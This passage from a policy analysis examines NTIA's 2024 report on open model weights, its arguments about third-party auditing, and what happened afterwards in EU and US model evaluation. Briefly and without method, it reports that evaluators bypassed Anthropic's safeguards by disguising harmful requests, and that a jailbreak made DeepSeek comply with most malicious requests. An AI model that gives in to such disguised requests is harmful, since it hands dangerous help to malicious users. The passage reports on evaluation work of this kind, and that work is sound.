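The European Union has gone furthest in writing down terms for outside evaluators. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For models that may pose systemic risks, roughly the most capable ones, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to doing their own tests. A company may instead rely on its own tests alone if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if it has searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

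After release, signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can publish the weights or instead provide access through an API, on their premises, or on hardware they supply.

Several of its terms address the complaints about developers' control. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, may not train its models on their tests without permission, and ordinarily may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted. But the company still sets the criteria for selecting evaluators, and it can delay publication longer if disclosure would materially increase the risk.

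In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, published an evaluation of GPT-5 conducted under a private agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI let METR see some of the model's reasoning, which ordinary users cannot read in full, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. This access let METR draw firmer conclusions, although some of them rested on OpenAI's assurances. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report because it drew on confidential information. METR said it had not accepted this condition for any other report on its website.

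Government evaluators have had some success without the weights. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute several versions of its models and safeguards, including unprotected ones, along with internal documentation. The evaluators found a way to disguise harmful requests that bypassed the safeguards so broadly that Anthropic redesigned part of the system. This supports the claim that selected auditors can find serious faults. However, the account is Anthropic's own and the company chose to collaborate, so it provides little evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

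The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model even if the company is reluctant. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to begin using these powers in August 2026. They apply when a company's own information is insufficient or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks, so they give outside researchers no general right to examine a model.

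## What NTIA concluded about audits, and what followed

On 30 July 2024 NTIA advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights "at this time". NTIA thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect evidence of risks and benefits, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting some future models. Its advice on audits was mostly about closed-weight models, whose capabilities it saw as an early warning of what open models would soon be able to do.

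### Why NTIA decided against restrictions

NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict weights, for example through a ban, export controls, licences or compulsory structured access. It could monitor both open and closed models and build its capacity to respond. Or it could leave developers alone, and perhaps promote openness with subsidies and procurement rules.

NTIA thought restrictions might keep dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states. But they would also make advanced models less transparent and slow safety research, and they would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. On transparency, it cited the National Association of Manufacturers, which wrote that weights let outsiders check that a model is fit for purpose. A hands-off policy would burden developers least, but would leave the government less able to understand the risks. NTIA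 chose monitoring, though it admitted that monitoring would be expensive and might force companies to disclose sensitive information, and that the government did not yet have the capacity to do it.

NTIA's main argument against an immediate ban was that it would cut off evidence. Researchers and regulators learn about models partly by studying published ones, so a government that banned publication would find it harder to tell whether the ban was justified. This is a good argument, but it applies only in part, because weights that are already public would stay in circulation and structured access could provide some of the evidence about new models. NTIA itself suggested structured access for researchers when a model might be dangerous and too little is known about it.

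NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence also has a drawback. Most research is on models that are already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release, when it is too late.

### The passage on auditing

In a section of about a page headed "Auditing and Accountability", NTIA wrote that published weights make it easier for neutral third parties to audit a model and check the developer's safety tests. It said the weights alone are not enough for more exhaustive testing, but that access to them "is necessary for most useful testing of foundation models".

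NTIA was right that the weights are not enough, as many supporters of openness had said. But its claim that weights are "necessary for most useful testing" is too strong. Bommasani and his co-authors had called weights essential only for several forms of research, and auditors have found serious faults through hosted services. The claim is also hard to reconcile with NTIA's own proposal for outside audits of closed-weight models. If those auditors can do useful work without the weights, the weights are often unnecessary. If developers are to give them the weights privately, the public still doesn't need them. Either way, the claim doesn't show that auditing requires publishing the weights.

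NTIA gave three reasons why outside audits increase accountability:

- Developers can use the findings to improve their next models, and other developers can avoid the same faults.
- Audits hold developers to account for their internal checks, and hold companies that build on a model responsible for which one they chose.
- People who know what models can do are more likely to trust the technology and can better prepare for its risks.

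These reasons for outside audits apply regardless of who has the weights. A vetted laboratory with private access could provide nearly all of these benefits, as long as it was free to publish its results. Publishing the weights adds the most benefit for companies choosing a model. For example, a hospital that wants to summarise patient records can download several open models and test each on its own records, without asking a developer's permission or sending the records to anyone.

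### What the endnotes support

For its sentence about the need for weights, NTIA cited only its own March 2024 report on AI accountability, where it had called independent audits central to any accountability structure. That is a different point, because audits can be central whether or not auditors have the weights. NTIA later wrote that accessible weights, data and code make oversight more effective. For this it cited Barrett's warning that safeguards can be removed, which is an argument for caution about publication.

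An editing mistake may explain the Barrett citation. Near the end of the report, notes 273 to 278 each contain the source for the next reference in the text. For example, the note for a statement about making deepfakes with a personal computer cites a test of how ethically AI behaves in games, and the source on deepfakes is one note earlier. Whatever the cause, the notes to the auditing passage cite no comment that argues for its main claim.

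NTIA had comments from both sides of the dispute but discussed neither side in its passage on auditing. In note 193, which supports a passing mention of auditing in the chapter on competition and research, it quoted IBM, RAND and CDT on the value of deep access. In note 191, it quoted RAND and Barrett on structured access and added that there may be other ways to achieve similar benefits for research.

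### Whether auditing passes NTIA's own test

NTIA's test requires a marginal benefit to come from future releases, and auditing meets this condition well. Auditors cannot use the weights of Llama 2 to check whether a developer has described its next model truthfully, so they have to examine each new model separately. For the same reason, they cannot replace an audit of a large model with a study of a smaller one, although researchers can develop many of their methods on small models.

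NTIA did not complete the most important comparison, which was with closed-weight models. It wrote that published weights "more readily" allow audits, and that was true compared with closed models as most developers offered them in 2024. But it did not ask how much of this advantage would remain if developers gave vetted auditors private access to the weights instead. Some surely would, because private access does not let just anyone run or repeat a test. NTIA did not estimate the value of that wider access, so the passage does not establish a marginal benefit by NTIA's own standard.

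NTIA was stricter about risks than about the benefits of auditing. In the same chapter, it followed its discussions of weapons and cyberattacks with sections on further research, in which it called the marginal risk unclear. It attached no similar warning to the benefits of auditing. This difference did not decide the recommendation, because NTIA declined to say whether the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks overall. A reader could reject the whole passage on auditing and still accept the recommendation on the grounds that there was little evidence of marginal risk.

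### What NTIA wanted audited

NTIA made four proposals about audits and testing:

- The government should standardise methods of testing and auditing where reasonable, while allowing for differences between models and their uses.
- It should encourage independent or government audits of certain closed-weight models, especially those more capable than the best open ones. Where appropriate, and where it has the authority, it should require them.
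- It should try to get independent researchers access to certain closed-weight models, in addition to the access of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models.
- It should set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become public, and the results should be public as far as possible.

The phrase "independent or government" presents independent and government examinations as interchangeable, although they have different strengths. Government testers may know classified details about weapons that no university laboratory could obtain. Independent auditors are better placed to investigate what a government would rather avoid examining, such as discrimination by a model its own agencies use. NTIA did not say which agency could require an audit of a closed-weight model.

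NTIA included audits in the first item on the executive summary's list of ways to collect evidence, but did not mention them in the corresponding list in its fact sheet of the same day. That list covered research, risk indicators and expert staff (NTIA, 2024).

The audits of closed models were meant to give the government time to act before open models gained the same abilities. NTIA expected open models to match the leading closed ones within months or years, and called this interval the "policymaking runway". Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that gives real help with making a biological weapon, and auditors establish this in March. If open models are a year behind, the government has about ten months to restrict the publication of similar weights or make the necessary materials harder to buy. If they are three months behind, it has about one month. Without an audit,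 the government might not discover the ability until an open model had it, when restricting the weights would be of little use.

In an appendix, NTIA illustrated how test results could lead to a decision. Evaluators would estimate how much expertise a person would need to make a weapon with the model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials sold by a specialist supplier without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the model or the materials. NTIA stressed that it was not proposing actual thresholds.

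This early warning works only if a dangerous ability appears in a closed model first. Tools for designing biological molecules are mostly open, as CSET noted, so there may be no closed predecessor to audit. NTIA accepted that the abilities of closed models should be only one of several warning signs.

### Reactions to the report

Supporters of open weights welcomed the decision not to restrict them, but said much less about audits. In a statement published by MeriTalk, Kevin Bankston of CDT said the evidence of benefits, including transparency, was much clearer than the evidence of new risks. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024) links openness to accountability and welcomes the plans for external research and greater transparency. In New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), the Open Technology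 Institute praised NTIA's focus on marginal risk. IBM, which had made one of the strongest claims that auditors need weights, was pleased with the recognition of open-source innovation.

Some coverage made the report sound more favourable to openness than it was. Nextgov reported in *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* that NTIA found the weights of general-purpose models should be public, but NTIA had only advised against restricting them for the time being. PBS's headline, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024), was more accurate.

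The most substantial response on auditing came from Cody Venzke of the ACLU. In *NTIA’s Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024) argued that policymakers should concentrate on harmful uses instead of restricting weights across the board. Among other measures, he suggested requiring tests and audits throughout a system's development and use, and prohibiting uses whose harms to civil rights cannot be mitigated. His approach suits employers or landlords that use AI to choose between applicants, because a regulator can identify them and demand an audit. It does little about criminals who run downloaded models in private, the main worry of those who wanted restrictions.

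NTIA adopted the Center for AI Policy's March call for better monitoring but not its call for restrictions. Aaronson later complained that NTIA barely used the comments, and the passage on auditing is consistent with that.

### Policy on open weights since the report

NTIA's recommendations were advisory, and Biden left office less than six months after receiving them. In January 2025, his Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, in line with NTIA's recommendation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

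Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 more directly weakened NTIA's plan for collecting evidence. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to send the government the results of their safety tests, which NTIA had cited as a step towards better evidence. This requirement gave officials information about models that outsiders could not examine, though it was not independent auditing, because the developers tested their own models.

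The new administration supported open weights more strongly than NTIA had. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) said that developers should decide whether to release their weights and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that academic researchers often need weights and training data for rigorous experiments, which is close to the commenters' case for white-box audits. It also asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The plan supported government evaluations of national security risks but did not propose requiring independent audits.

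### Government testing since the report

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements provided the government testing that NTIA had wanted but did not give independent researchers access. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

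CAISI has also tested models without any agreement. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) covers models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights CAISI downloaded and ran on its own servers. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot.

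Because DeepSeek's weights were public, CAISI could run these evaluations without the company's permission and without revealing the test questions to it. Structured access would probably not have allowed this, since a Chinese company has little reason to give a US agency special access. CAISI mostly gave the models tasks and studied their behavior, so it benefited more from independence from the developer than from being able to examine the models' internals.

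CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to beat Chinese AI, so an outside check on its work is valuable. Other researchers can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the tests on the same models, which they cannot do for the closed American models in the comparison.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of a model at the government's request.

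Early access of this kind could provide the advance warning NTIA wanted. But NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to closed models, and it wanted the results of tests done before weights are released to be made public as far as possible. In early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good the government's tests are, let alone use the findings in their own audits.

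### How far open models lag behind

The value of early access depends on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued in its comment that this lag had fallen from about 28 months to between eight and ten. The 28-month figure is doubtful because it measures how long an open model took to approach GPT-2, whose weights were also public. Meta thought that no general estimate was possible.

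Later estimates of the gap also depend on what is compared. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI used an index combining many benchmarks to estimate that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Most of the best Chinese models have public weights. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind.

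Even a seven-month lag would be much shorter than the longest estimates in the 2024 comments, and would leave little time to test a closed model, agree on what the results mean and put a restriction into force. If the lag after a model's release is three months, seeing the model 30 days before release gives about a third more time for this work.
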